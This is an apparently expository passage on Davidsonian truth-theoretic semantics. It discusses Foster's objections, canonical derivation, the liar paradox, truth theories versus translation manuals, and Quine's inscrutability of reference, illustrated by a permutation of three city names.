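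The added clause can go almost anywhere. In *Fostering Liars*, Pietroski puts one into the axiom for a name, and then into the rule for joining a name to a verb, with the same effect. Soames notes that one can also replace a term with any other that applies to the same things. If all and only animals with hearts have kidneys, a theory can give having kidneys as the condition for "has a heart" to apply. Davidson required a finite set of axioms because otherwise a theory could take every T-sentence as an axiom, as Stich explains in *Davidson's Semantic Program* (1976). This requirement doesn't rule out the altered theory of French, which has six axioms, just like the original.

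Davidson wrote in 1967 that a theory that got every sentence right would lack nothing essential to meaning. By that standard the altered theory lacks nothing essential, but "Marie dort" plainly has nothing to do with astronomy. According to Rumfitt, Davidson accepted in 1976 that Foster had refuted his original conjecture. He still believed that further constraints could exclude the altered theories.

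### Whether more observations would help

The interpreter who studied Dano, the farmer of the previous section, distinguished "is asleep" from "is asleep and lying down" by waiting for a horse to doze on its feet. To distinguish axiom 3 from axiom 3* in the same way, she would need to find someone asleep while the earth stood still, and she will not. If the added clause is "and 2 + 2 = 4", no possible case would distinguish the two axioms.

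She can also use the other sentences that speakers accept as evidence. Suppose a villager, Luc, rejects "La terre bouge" ("The earth moves") and thinks the sun goes round us. He accepts "Marie dort" whenever he sees Marie asleep. On the altered theory, he contradicts himself each time, because he accepts a sentence that requires the earth to move. On the original theory, he is consistent and only wrong about astronomy, so charity favours that theory.

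Heck makes a related point in *Meaning and Truth-Conditions*. If "Snow is white" meant that snow is white and arithmetic is incomplete, we would not expect people who know no logic to accept it, yet they do. Heck thinks Davidson cannot use this observation, because it concerns what is going on in speakers' minds, and Davidson did not let the interpreter start with that. This seems too strict in Luc's case. His rejection of "La terre bouge" is the sort of evidence Davidson allowed, and the interpreter can learn what the sentence means as she learns everything else. Similarly, if a three-year-old accepts "Marie dort", an interpreter who credits the child with believing a result in mathematical logic explains the child's behaviour badly and violates the principle of humanity.

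So patterns of acceptance can exclude more of these theories than comparing sentences with the passing scene would suggest. They exclude clauses that some speaker doubts or can't think about. But they may not be able to exclude a clause that nobody could doubt, such as "and everything is identical with itself". Luc accepts that, and so does the child, in whatever sense people believe such things. A theory with this clause gets the meaning of "dort" only slightly wrong, but the hope was that the constraints would leave only interpretive theories.

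Heck searched Davidson's papers for an argument that a theory with an idle clause could not fit the interpreter's evidence, and found none. Heck's explanation is that Davidson found the matter obvious because he thought that what people believe and intend, like what their words mean, depends entirely on which sentences they hold true and when. If so, two communities that accept the same sentences in the same circumstances cannot differ in what they intend to communicate, and such intentions cannot hide a meaning. Heck thinks the communities could differ, and anyone who agrees has no reason to expect the interpreter's evidence to pick out the right theory. The reply to Foster therefore depends on the claim that behaviour exhausts the facts, so it can't also support that claim.

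### Laws and necessary truths

Davidson requires T-sentences to be lawlike, which excludes accidental matches because the T-sentences must also hold in merely possible cases. "Snow is white" can't be matched with "grass is green", because if a drought turned the grass brown, snow would still be white and "Snow is white" would still be true. "Marie dort" can't mean that Marie is sleeping and the earth moves, because if the earth had stood still, a French speaker who said it of a sleeping Marie would still have been right. "Has a heart" can't be matched with "has kidneys", because we can describe an animal with a heart and no kidneys, even if it may not be biologically viable, and "has a heart" would be true of it.

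The lawlikeness requirement does not exclude clauses that could not have been false. Soames gives an Italian example:

1. "Firenze è una bella città" is true in Italian if and only if Florence is a beautiful city.
2. "Firenze è una bella città" is true in Italian if and only if Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete.

The added clause refers to a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roughly, no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. The theorem is true in all possible circumstances, as 2 + 2 = 4 is. So the right-hand side of (2) is true in any circumstances where the right-hand side of (1) is. If (1) is a law, then (2) is too. Yet a person can say that Florence is beautiful without any opinion about arithmetic.

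Foster himself suggested requiring the two sides of a T-sentence to agree in all possible circumstances, but Heck points out that the same example defeats this requirement. Heck also thinks the requirement may exclude correct T-sentences. English speakers might have used "snow is white" to mean that coal is white. Then the sentence would have been false even though snow was white. To avoid this, the T-sentence would have to be explicitly about English as it actually is.

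Pietroski doubts that we should look to possible circumstances to explain meaning. "All snow, if there is any, is snow" and "All grass, if there is any, is grass" are both true in every possible circumstance, but one is about snow and the other about grass. He is also sure that "Snow is white" and "Grass is green" differ in meaning, but much less sure that snow could have been white without grass being green. If the difference in meaning consisted in that possibility, his confidence in the first claim should depend on his confidence in the second. He considers this argument suggestive, not decisive, which seems right, since people are often surer of a fact than of what it consists in.

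### Preferring the simplest theory

The most natural complaint about axiom 3* is that the extra clause does no work. Davidson's note about snow and grass appealed to simplicity too, with its phrase about a "reasonably simple" theory, and he needed the qualification. Pietroski shows how to write an axiom that treats one combination of words as an exception, and his device yields the very T-sentence that Davidson thought it hard to derive. Suppose a theory of English has this rule:

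> A noun followed by "is white" is true if and only if either the noun is "snow" and grass is green, or the noun is not "snow" and what it refers to is white.

The rule gives the usual conditions for "Milk is white" and "That is white". For "Snow is white", once we strike out the alternative that does not apply, it gives the condition that grass is green. So a theory can work from the structure of sentences and match the truth value of every sentence, yet still give "Snow is white" the wrong meaning.

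Everybody would prefer the ordinary axiom, but that preference may not be a guide to meaning. In Dano's case it was justified, because the simple axiom went on making correct predictions and an axiom with exceptions would not have. The idle clause "and everything is identical with itself" is different. Axioms 3 and 3* make "Marie dort" true in the same circumstances, and adding the clause does not seem to change any prediction about what speakers will accept. We might leave it out for convenience, but that would not be evidence that French speakers don't mean it.

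A better reason might come from learning. Children probably don't acquire idle clauses, so the simplest axioms that fit are likely the ones speakers follow. This is plausible, and a linguist could investigate it. But it is a claim about how people's minds work, and Davidson said he was not making claims of that kind. It also makes the simple theory correct because of something about the learner other than behaviour, which both theories fit equally well.

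Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary in which the interpreter writes her theory. If her own language had a single verb "to slerth", meaning to sleep while the earth moves, axiom 3* would be as short as axiom 3. Sometimes two axioms are equally simple. In every possible case, a flat figure with straight edges has three sides if and only if it has three angles. If a language has one short word for these figures, an axiom that uses "has three sides" is as simple as one that uses "has three angles", so she can't choose between them by simplicity. She would have to look at how speakers explain the word, or what they count when they are unsure whether it applies.

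### Repairs that assume some meaning

Two other proposals rule out the idle clause directly. According to Stich, one of Davidson's requirements is that a theory should state what a sentence means using the same concepts as the sentence itself. "Dort" does not seem to involve a concept of the earth or of number, so a clause about either breaks the rule. The rule is hard to apply to an unknown language, because the interpreter would need to know what "dort" means to know which concepts a French speaker expresses with it.

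Rumfitt proposes that a theory of meaning should admit only axioms that record linguistic conventions, so that we can read a sentence's meaning off its canonical T-sentence. In his 1970 lectures Davidson held that the conditions for speaking the truth are a matter of convention. English speakers apply "is white" to white things by convention, but no convention of English connects the word with the earth's motion. Foster's axiom follows only if one adds a fact of astronomy to the convention, so Rumfitt's restriction excludes it.

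Davidson never gave this reply. By 1974 he wanted an account of meaning that "makes no essential use of unexplained linguistic concepts", and the concept of a linguistic convention is one of these. Rumfitt thinks Davidson should have kept to the more modest aim. If the aim is to explain how a truth theory can state what sentences mean, the repair is a good one, and it relies only on what ordinary speakers know. It is less helpful on whether behaviour fixes meaning. French speakers' practice conforms equally well to a convention of applying "dort" to sleepers and to a convention of applying it to sleepers while the earth moves. Something has to make one of these the convention they follow, and we still have to ask whether their behaviour can do that.

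### What canonical derivation settles

Some philosophers answer Foster by appealing to canonical derivation. Separating Foster's problem from what Heck calls the many T-sentences problem helps show what this appeal can achieve.

The many T-sentences problem arises even within a single, entirely correct theory. If we can prove "A if and only if B" and can also prove C, we can conclude "A if and only if B and C". So the original theory of French, together with some arithmetic, implies that "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4, along with endlessly many similar T-sentences. We therefore need some way to pick out the T-sentence that is supposed to give the meaning of "Marie dort".

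Canonical derivation does this by limiting the steps of the proof. At each step we may apply an axiom to the expression it is about or replace one side of an equivalence with the other, but we may not bring in a separately proved truth of arithmetic or logic. The derivation must stop once it no longer mentions any French words, as when the axioms for the name and the verb in "Marie dort" lead to "Mary is sleeping".

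Martin Davies gave a precise definition of such derivations in 1981, and Max Kölbel defended this approach to Foster's problem in 2001. In *Permutations and Foster Problems*, Williams describes the result as the "first" T-sentence one reaches, before any further logical moves.

Some critics have called the restriction arbitrary. Heck answers that the meanings of a sentence's parts, and the way they combine, wholly determine what the sentence means. A proof that uses only this information therefore has some claim to give the meaning, while a proof that also uses arithmetic adds something that is not in the sentence. This answer is convincing, and it assumes nothing about what happens in speakers' heads. Other philosophers, by contrast, treat the restricted rules as a hypothesis about how the human language faculty works.

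Foster's problem involves two theories, and each has canonical theorems of its own.

| | Theory with the original axiom 3 | Theory with "and 2 + 2 = 4" added to axiom 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical condition for "Marie dort" | Mary is sleeping | Mary is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Condition also provable by adding arithmetic | Mary is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4 | Mary is sleeping |

Williams points out that if both theories can prove the added clause, they imply all the same T-sentences. Their canonical T-sentences still differ, but that difference does not show which theory is right, because the altered theory derives its longer T-sentence by the same permitted steps, as in the derivation with the moving earth in (a) to (e) above.

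A defender can require the correct theory to yield, by canonical derivation, the T-sentences that the interpreter has gathered from her observations. If she has recorded that "Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is sleeping, the altered theory fails, since its canonical T-sentence is longer. But Williams asks why she should have recorded that T-sentence rather than the longer one. She saw people accept "Marie dort" when Marie was asleep, and on every such occasion everything was also identical with itself. He calls this the "which data?" question and does not claim to answer it. He also argues that an answer would rule out either both Foster's theories and theories with reshuffled references, which a later section takes up, or neither.

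Kölbel also proposed extending truth theories to yield statements of what sentences mean. Gross objected that context-dependent sentences, questions and commands are obstacles to this. Even if the extension works, it doesn't help in choosing the axioms, because an altered theory extended in the same way would yield the statement that "Marie dort" means that Mary is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4. The next section deals with Foster's second objection, about whether knowing an interpretive theory is enough if one doesn't know that it is interpretive.

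### Foster's problem and the liar paradox

Foster's altered theories, like the original theory of French, imply only true T-sentences. Pietroski argues that no complete truth theory for a natural language could do even that, because such languages contain the word "true". He imagines a box holding four slips of paper, with a sentence on each:

1. 1 + 1 = 2
2. 2 + 2 = 5
3. 3 + 3 = 7
4. Three of the sentences in the box are not true.

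Suppose that sentence 4 is true. Then only two of the four sentences are not true, which contradicts sentence 4. So sentence 4 is not true. Neither are sentences 2 and 3, which makes three. Now consider the T-sentence for sentence 4: "Three of the sentences in the box are not true" is true if and only if three of the sentences in the box are not true. The right-hand side holds and the left-hand side does not, so the T-sentence is false, along with any theory that implies it.

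This is a version of the liar paradox, the ancient puzzle about a speaker who says that what he is now saying is false. In 1967 Davidson wrote that the difficulty "deserves a serious answer, and I wish I had one". He suggested that philosophers could work on the parts of a language in which it does not arise. Pietroski finds this awkward for someone with Davidson's view of meaning. The defence against the snow and grass objection relied on the theory covering every sentence, so Davidson cannot easily leave some out when they cause trouble. English speakers also seem to understand "is not true" in the same way as they understand "is not blue".

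One familiar repair is to restrict the T-sentences. *Liar, Liar, Theory on Fire (Part Two)*, a 2012 post on the blog Faculty of Language, considers a sentence named Lari, which reads "Lari is false." A theory might imply only that *if* Lari is a legitimate candidate for truth, then it is true if and only if it is false. This keeps the theory consistent, since Lari may be illegitimate. But the legitimacy condition does not appear in the sentence, and in that way it resembles Foster's added clause, "and the earth moves." Anyone who accepts the condition as harmless will find it harder to explain why Foster's clause is not.

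Another repair gives paradoxical sentences a third value, neither true nor false. Pietroski replies that sentence 4 would still not be true, so the box would still contain three sentences that are not true, and the T-sentence for sentence 4 would still fail.

He compares the two objections to a pincer, because progress on either problem tends to make the other worse. To exclude Foster's theories, a defender wants plain axioms and very few rules of inference, so that only what the words contribute can get into a T-sentence. But to cope with the liar paradox, the defender wants special conditions and a more sophisticated notion of truth.

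The liar paradox is a problem for anyone who reasons about truth, so it would be hasty to abandon truth theories because of it alone. Someone could also accept it as an objection to stating meanings as truth conditions and still hold that behaviour fixes meaning in some other form. But it is a particular problem for Davidson's method of testing a theory. Foster's T-sentences are true without being interpretive, whereas the T-sentence for sentence 4 looks interpretive, since its right-hand side repeats the sentence, but is false. Some philosophers, including Lepore and Ludwig, have responded that a truth theory can be correct as a theory of meaning even if some of its T-sentences are false. Davidson's interpreter can't easily accept this response, because she was relying on the truth of T-sentences to find the meaning.

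## Whether knowing a truth theory is enough to understand a speaker

Foster's second objection, also from 1976, applies even to an interpreter who has avoided every theory with an added clause and reached an interpretive truth theory for Italian. She could know everything the theory states and still misunderstand every sentence of Italian, because the theory does not state that it is interpretive.

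Davidson had given up on theories that imply statements of the form "*s* means that *p*", so he needed some other reason to count a truth theory as a theory of meaning. As Soames reconstructs it, his reason was that anyone who knew a suitable truth theory for a language would know enough to understand it. Foster denied this. If a sentence means that it is raining, then it is true if and only if it is raining, but a sentence can have that truth condition without meaning that it is raining.

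### Maria's mistake

Soames illustrates the objection with a woman called Maria, who knows an interpretive truth theory for a simple part of Italian. She knows that "Firenze è una bella città" is true in Italian if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. She also believes, correctly, that arithmetic is incomplete. These two beliefs imply that the Italian sentence is true if and only if Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete, and Maria takes this longer condition to be what the sentence means. She makes the same mistake about every other sentence the theory covers. When an Italian speaker says that Florence is a beautiful city, she will report that he also said that arithmetic is incomplete.

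Maria is right about when each Italian sentence is true, but she does not understand Italian. Her false beliefs about meaning might explain this, so Soames changes the case to remove them. Maria is now undecided between the short and long readings of every sentence. She still does not understand Italian, because she does not know that the sentence about Florence means that Florence is a beautiful city, and she cannot learn this from the truth theory.

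Maria could learn what she is missing by talking to Italians, many of whom call Florence beautiful without having any views about arithmetic. But she would then be relying on evidence about their beliefs, which a truth theory for Italian doesn't contain. Davidson's radical interpreter is better placed because she works out beliefs and meanings together, while Maria has the finished theory without the work that led to it. This limits the damage to radical interpretation, but it doesn't save the claim that knowing a truth theory is enough to understand a speaker.

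### Davidson's reply to Foster

Davidson conceded the point. Even when an interpreter has a theory that satisfies Convention T, he wrote, "nothing in the theory itself tells him this", a remark that Khatchirian (2018), in *Truth, Meaning, and Interpretation*, quotes. In his "Reply to Foster" (1976) he proposed that the interpreter must know something of this form:

> Some truth theory for Italian that meets the proper constraints states that …

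The axioms of the theory fill the gap, and the "proper constraints" are whatever guarantees that a theory is interpretive. The word "states" matters because a person has to know what the theory states as well as that it is interpretive. An English speaker who can't read Hungarian might know that a certain set of Hungarian sentences is an interpretive truth theory for Italian, but she would learn no Italian from it.

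Soames sets out how Maria might use this knowledge to correct her mistake:

1. Some interpretive truth theory for Italian states that … (here come the axioms).
2. What the theory states entails that "Firenze è una bella città" is true in Italian if and only if Florence is a beautiful city.
3. So one of the T-sentences that follow from the theory states exactly that.
4. The theory is interpretive, so the right-hand side of this T-sentence means the same as the Italian sentence.
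5. The right-hand side states that Florence is a beautiful city, so the Italian sentence does too.
6. Therefore "Firenze è una bella città" means in Italian that Florence is a beautiful city.

He finds a gap at step 4, where the many T-sentences problem comes up again. Maria can know that the theory is interpretive without knowing which of its T-sentences to use. A defender of Davidson can fill this gap by adding the rules for canonical derivation to what Maria must know.

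Step 3 has a subtler flaw. It depends on the assumption that whenever one fact entails another, we can logically derive a sentence stating the second from a sentence stating the first. Cicero and Tully were the same man. On some views of names, "Cicero admires Tully" states only that this man admires himself, which entails that someone admires himself. But we cannot derive "Someone admires himself" from "Cicero admires Tully" by logic alone, because the names are different words. Soames thinks that if any example of this sort is correct, the inference to step 3 is invalid. A defender can avoid this problem by having Maria reason about the theory's sentences instead of about the facts they state.

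Soames's other objection is harder to answer. Nothing in the six steps depends on the word "true". If we replace it with "false" throughout the theory, one result is that "Firenze è una bella città" is false if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. This is wrong, but the right-hand side still translates the Italian sentence, so Maria can still work out the correct meaning. She needs only a formula with an Italian sentence named on one side and its translation used on the other. Soames concludes that the truth theory is a useful aid for finding translations, but that one could in principle do without it.

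### Knowledge about a truth theory

Lepore and Ludwig built on Davidson's reply. They gave up the idea that a truth theory is itself a theory of meaning, and identified the theory of meaning with a body of knowledge about a truth theory. Ludwig, in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, lists what someone would have to know, using a scrap of French almost identical to the one in the first section:

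1. which sentences are the axioms of the truth theory;
2. what each axiom means;
3. that the theory is interpretive;
4. the rules of inference;
5. which T-sentences count as canonical.

Three of the rules come from ordinary canonical derivation. The fourth, which is new, lets us replace "is true in French if and only if" with "means in French that", but only in a canonical T-sentence of an interpretive theory. The reasoning for "Marie dort" goes as follows.

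- (a) By canonical derivation, "Marie dort" is true in French if and only if Mary is sleeping.
- (b) The theory is interpretive, so the right-hand side of (a) translates "Marie dort".
- (c) Therefore "Marie dort" means in French that Mary is sleeping.

Maria could not reach her longer reading this way, because she would have to bring in a theorem about arithmetic, which the rules forbid. The new rule is safe only because of the third item on the list. Khatchirian objects that Kölbel's similar rule lacks this safeguard and so lets false statements of meaning follow from true axioms.

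Miguel Hoeltje objected in 2013 that the second item on the list is too weak. Suppose the theory of French is written in Serbian. We could be told that a long Serbian sentence means that any name followed by "dort" is true if and only if what the name refers to is sleeping, without knowing what each Serbian word contributes. We could not then follow a derivation in Serbian. Ludwig accepts this and adds the grammar of the metalanguage, here Serbian, to the list. If we know which Serbian words are names, variables and connectives, and what the whole sentence means, we can work out that "spava" means "is sleeping".

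The amended list does not include the truth theory itself. The interpreter needs to know what the theory's axioms are and what they mean, but she need not believe them. Ludwig, in *What Is the Role of a Truth Theory in a Meaning Theory?*, uses this point to deal with sentences that cause trouble for truth theories. One is Lari, the sentence from the previous section that reads "Lari is false". Its T-sentence leads to a contradiction, but it is still correct that "Lari is false" means that Lari is false. Sentences with vague words are another example. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, then on Ludwig's view the T-sentence for "He is bald" is neither true nor false, but it is still true that the sentence means that he is bald.

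### What the interpreter has to confirm

The third item on Lepore and Ludwig's list is the knowledge that Maria lacked. If we already know French, we can easily stipulate that a theory is interpretive, but a radical interpreter has to find out whether it is. In 1973 Davidson seemed to think that a theory would be interpretive if a radical interpreter could confirm it. Lepore and Ludwig found a puzzle in this. In *Comments on Donald Davidson*, a review of their 2005 book, Evnine presents the puzzle as a choice between two readings.

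On the first reading, Davidson was requiring us to confirm the theory as radical interpreters, from behavioural evidence. But if such evidence confirms only that the theory is true, Foster's first objection applies, because a true theory need not be interpretive.

On the other reading, we must know that a radical interpreter has confirmed or could confirm the theory. As noted in an earlier section, this gives the wrong answer to the second question about Kurt, because we would have to study the interpreter, perhaps by checking her notebooks, instead of Kurt. It is also unclear why her success should matter. If she could confirm only that the theory is true, we still learn nothing about meaning from knowing that she could confirm it.

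Lepore and Ludwig think Davidson should have required the interpreter to confirm both that the theory is true and that it is interpretive, meaning that its axioms give translations. This may seem to assume too much, because the interpreter was not supposed to start with any notion of meaning. According to Evnine, they reply that this restriction applies only to how she describes her evidence, not to the hypothesis she is testing. Similarly, a doctor can describe a child's rash and temperature without using the word "measles" and then conclude that the child has measles.

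The reply is fair, but if a radical interpreter's ability to confirm a theory doesn't show that the theory is interpretive, Evnine is unsure what would. The interpreter who studied Dano had his nods, his gestures and the state of his animals as evidence. That evidence supported both her claim that "Seta dun" is true when the horse is eating and her claim that "Seta dun" means that the horse is eating. Perhaps charity further supports the second claim, since his nods would make less sense if they also expressed a belief about arithmetic.

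That would be enough to correct Maria, but not to exclude a clause that every speaker takes for granted, so the second objection leaves the same difficulty as the first. Lepore and Ludwig themselves concluded that no radical interpreter could confirm that a theory is interpretive, for reasons discussed in a later section.

### Whether a translation manual would do as well

If the interpreter need not even believe the truth theory, it is unclear why she should use one. Speaks (2006), in *Truth theories, translation manuals, and theories of meaning*, argued that truth theories supplemented to yield statements of meaning do no better than translation manuals. Soames (2008) similarly held that a truth theory with canonical derivations helps an interpreter only by giving her a translation of each sentence, which she could get in other ways. An English speaker who learns from a manual that "Marie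 dort" translates as "Mary is sleeping" seems to have everything she needs to understand the sentence.

Ludwig answers that one can know what a translation manual states and understand neither language, as the first section showed with German and Hungarian. The English speaker does better because she already understands English. Davidson made much the same point in 1973. A person who uses a manual to interpret someone also relies on knowing that one of the languages is her own and how to interpret it, and the manual states neither.

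Khatchirian does not think this settles the matter, because the truth theory needs supplementing too, as Maria's case showed. If we may add the knowledge that the theory is interpretive, we may surely add to the manual the knowledge that its second language is our own. Either will then be enough for understanding the speaker. The supplemented manual works only for people who understand that second language, while Davidson wanted a theory that would work for any interpreter. Khatchirian objects that Davidson never explained why the theory should do so.

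Ludwig's other, stronger argument is about how sentences are built. In his earlier chapter, he imagines a language with a name, "a", and a predicate, "R", which speakers can put in either order. A manual translates each word and each arrangement into a second language that has the same two orders. Even if we learn that the second language's name refers to Alfred and its predicate means "is round", we still cannot interpret either arrangement. Both might mean that Alfred is round, or the sentence with the name first might mean that he is round and the other that he is not. A truth theory would have to include the answer, since it needs an axiom giving the conditions in which each arrangement is true.

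Manuals also leave out how meaning depends on the occasion. A manual pairs the Welsh "Rydw i yn darllen" with "I am reading" but doesn't specify who has to be reading for the sentence to be true. According to the T-sentence, the Welsh sentence is true for a speaker at a time if and only if that speaker is reading at that time. From this we can infer that when Gwen uses the sentence at noon, it means that Gwen is reading at noon.

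An English speaker would manage without any of this, because she knows how English words combine and whom "I" refers to, but she would be relying on knowledge of English that the manual does not explain. So Ludwig is right that a truth theory contains more than a manual does. But the additional content is about what makes sentences true, and Khatchirian points out that it can be of value only if "true" in the theory really means true and the T-sentences are correct. This is hard to reconcile with Ludwig's way of handling Lari and vague words, which was to say that a truth theory need not be true to serve its purpose. Khatchirian notes that Lepore and Ludwig seem to disagree here. Lepore, unlike Ludwig, is inclined to think that the theory must be true to shed light on the structure of the language.

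Ludwig also concedes a point that affects both sides. The statement that "Marie dort" means that Mary is sleeping helps only those who understand the words "Mary is sleeping". Being told which proposition the French sentence expresses is not enough to understand it either. Suppose we name that proposition "Bob". The statement that "Marie dort" means Bob assigns the same proposition to the French sentence as before, but anyone can take it in without learning any French. Ludwig concludes that no body of stated facts will give a person understanding of a language unless she already understands some language. Soames reaches a similar view for a different reason. He argues that we often know that a sentence means what it does partly because we understand it, so such knowledge cannot explain our understanding.

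This is not much of a handicap for someone interpreting Kurt, because she already has a language and needs only to match his words with hers. But it limits what her success could explain. To know how words come to mean anything in the first place, we will have to look at how people use them, including how she uses her own, and not at the theory she ends up with.

### What speakers know about their own sentences

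Khatchirian argues that philosophers will find no real role for truth as long as they ask what knowledge would let an interpreter understand a speaker, which she thinks is the wrong question. Michael Williams suggested in 1999 that "is true" serves in truth theories only to turn the name of a sentence into something that can stand beside "if and only if". Any expression of the right grammatical type could do the same, whatever it meant.

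Truth seems dispensable to the interpreter's method as well as to her results, even though she has to make the speaker's beliefs mostly true. As Khatchirian points out, this rule only requires her to attribute to Kurt the belief that it is raining if it is raining, the belief that the shop is shut if the shop is shut, and so on. The word "true" saves her from listing the cases. She is also supposed to take Kurt's simplest sentences to be about the things around him that cause him to accept them. That rule matters a good deal, but a translator could follow it by matching his sentences with sentences of her own that the same things cause her to accept.

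She proposes that a truth theory describes what speakers know about their own language. Kurt knows that "Es regnet", when he says it, is true if and only if it is raining near him, and he relies on this when he chooses those words to tell someone about the weather. The theory explains how he can know such things about endlessly many sentences, by deriving them from what he knows about a limited number of words. On this account, we can no longer replace truth with another concept. If we replace "true" with "false" in the theory, an interpreter may still get the right translations from it, but we would credit Kurt with a belief that would make him avoid saying "Es regnet" in the rain, unless he wanted to mislead people.

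Kurt would not have to know the theory's axioms or the technical notion of satisfaction. The proposal therefore avoids an objection Soames raises to the idea that speakers store a whole truth theory in their minds. Soames argues that they would have to store it in an inner system of representation that they already understood. They could then pair the sentences of their language with sentences of that system, and would not need the truth theory.

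Khatchirian argues that Davidson should have accepted her view, and she finds traces of it in his writing. When he stated the truth conditions of his own sentence about the Koh-i-noor diamond in his own words, he thought he was uttering a tautology. Someone else who used the same words to state them would be making an empirical claim, which could be wrong. On the other side, Davidson wrote in "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" that we lose nothing by concentrating on what a hearer must know, since a speaker who is understood must know something corresponding to it. Khatchirian replies that the knowledge they share is knowledge of truth conditions, which the hearer may have reached through a translation manual that the speaker doesn't need to know about. This makes her view compatible with Davidson's, but most of what he wrote on the subject is about interpreters and takes some effort to read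 as being about speakers.

Under the proposal, a radical interpreter would also have to ask whether the speaker plausibly knows the interpreter's T-sentences, besides confirming that they are true. She could reasonably suppose that a French speaker knows that "Londres est belle" is true if and only if London is beautiful, but not that every Florentine knows the T-sentence with the clause about arithmetic. The theory that yields that T-sentence canonically would therefore fail the test.

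Maria is still a difficulty because she knows the right T-sentences but does not understand Italian, so understanding must take more than knowing T-sentences. Khatchirian says that we have no independent account of a speaker's understanding against which to judge whether this knowledge is enough. But we can see without such an account that Maria misunderstands Italian. Khatchirian has a better answer available, because she also holds that knowing truth conditions is only the central part of a speaker's competence, and that the rest lies in how the speaker draws on that knowledge. Maria would not talk as Italians do. She would hesitate to say "Firenze è una bella città" to a child, because she would think she was bringing up mathematical logic, and she would expect an argument if she said it to someone who rejected Gödel's theorem.

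An interpreter could notice these differences in behaviour. But if Maria's added clause were one that nobody ever doubts, such as "and everything is identical with itself", she might talk exactly like an Italian all her life. Davidson would then say that there was nothing for her to get wrong, while his critics would say that she had misunderstood every sentence.

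## Different references for words, same truth conditions for sentences

An interpreter can also account for every sentence speakers accept while matching their words with the wrong objects. Quine's example was "Gavagai", a sentence that speakers of an unknown language accept when a rabbit goes by. The linguist translates it as "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on its head, and a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the animal's life. Nobody can point at the rabbit without also pointing at a part and a stage. Quine concluded in *Word and Object* (1960) that what prompts people to accept the sentence does not settle which objects the word "gavagai" is true of.

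The linguist could try to settle what "gavagai" refers to by pointing to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that the word applies to whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replied, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the question assumes a translation of "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will say yes even if he is talking about parts. Quine thought that patterns of assent could identify a word for "not" or "and", but not one for "all" or "same", because the truth of sentences with "all" or "same" depends on which objects they are about. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor later objected to Quine with more elaborate questions. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that the linguist can always adjust the translations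 of other words to match, however odd the result.

Quine called his conclusion the inscrutability of reference. Nimtz (2005) points out that the name is misleading, since Quine claims that there is no fact about what the words refer to, not that the fact is hidden from us. Quine later said that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been better.

If there is no fact about whether a word refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts, the two candidates are at least closely related. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, calls this a moderate form of the thesis. In the extreme form, there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney, and the argument for it does not need unusual objects like rabbit stages.

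### Shifting the names of three cities

Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls the argument Quine's favourite. A proxy function is a rule that replaces each object with a stand-in. In the simplest case, called a permutation, the stand-ins are the same objects in a different order.

Take a small piece of French with three names, "Londres", "Vienne" and "Damas", and two predicates, "est en Europe" ("is in Europe") and "est au nord de" ("is north of"). On the standard theory the names refer to London, Vienna and Damascus. Now arrange the cities in a circle, so that Vienna comes after London, Damascus after Vienna, and London after Damascus. The shifted theory moves every name on by one place and adjusts the predicates:

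1. "Londres" refers to Vienna, "Vienne" refers to Damascus, and "Damas" refers to London.
2. A name followed by "est en Europe" is true if and only if the city before the one it refers to is in Europe.
3. A name followed by "est au nord de" and another name is true if and only if the city before the one the first name refers to is north of the city before the one the second name refers to.

On this theory, "est en Europe" applies to Vienna, which comes after London, and to Damascus, which comes after Vienna, but not to London, which comes after Damascus.

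| Sentence | Standard theory: cities named | Does the predicate apply? | Shifted theory: cities named | Does the predicate apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Londres est en Europe | London | yes | Vienna | yes |
| Vienne est en Europe | Vienna | yes | Damascus | yes |
| Damas est en Europe | Damascus | no | London | no |
| Londres est au nord de Vienne | London, Vienna | yes | Vienna, Damascus | yes |
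| Londres est au nord de Damas | London, Damascus | yes | Vienna, London | yes |
| Vienne est au nord de Damas | Vienna, Damascus | yes | Damascus, London | yes |
| Vienne est au nord de Londres | Vienna, London | no | Damascus, Vienna | no |
| Damas est au nord de Londres | Damascus, London | no | London, Vienna | no |
| Damas est au nord de Vienne | Damascus, Vienna | no | London, Damascus | no |

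Three more sentences, such as "Londres est au nord de Londres", use the same name twice. They are false on both theories, because no city is north of itself. So the theories agree about all twelve simple sentences, and therefore about every sentence speakers can build from them with "not" and "and".

The two theories also agree on the truth values of sentences with "every" and "some". "Every city is in Europe" is false on both because the predicate fails to apply to one city, Damascus on the standard theory and London on the shifted one. "Some city is north of all the others" is true on both, because of London on the standard theory and Vienna on the shifted one. The truth values match because the shift sends each city to exactly one city and leaves none out. For the same reason, "is the same city as" needs no adjustment, so asking about sameness would not help the linguist here who hoped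 to settle what "gavagai" refers to.

The two theories match wherever the cities are, because under axiom 2, whether "est en Europe" applies to a city depends on where the city before it is. If London moved to America, "Londres est en Europe" would become false on both theories. If the shifted theory had instead listed Vienna and Damascus as the things "est en Europe" applies to, the match would have depended on the cities' actual locations.

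### The general form

Williams states the argument for any permutation, written φ. Its inverse, φ⁻¹, takes each object back to where it came from. In the three-city case φ moves one place forward round the circle and φ⁻¹ moves one place back. Williams's example is "London is burning". On the standard theory "London" refers to London, and "is burning" applies to a thing if and only if it is burning. The permuted theory has these axioms instead:

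> "London" refers to φ(London).
>
> "is burning" applies to *x* if and only if φ⁻¹(*x*) is burning.

Together they make "London is burning" true if and only if φ⁻¹(φ(London)) is burning. Since φ⁻¹(φ(London)) is London, the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

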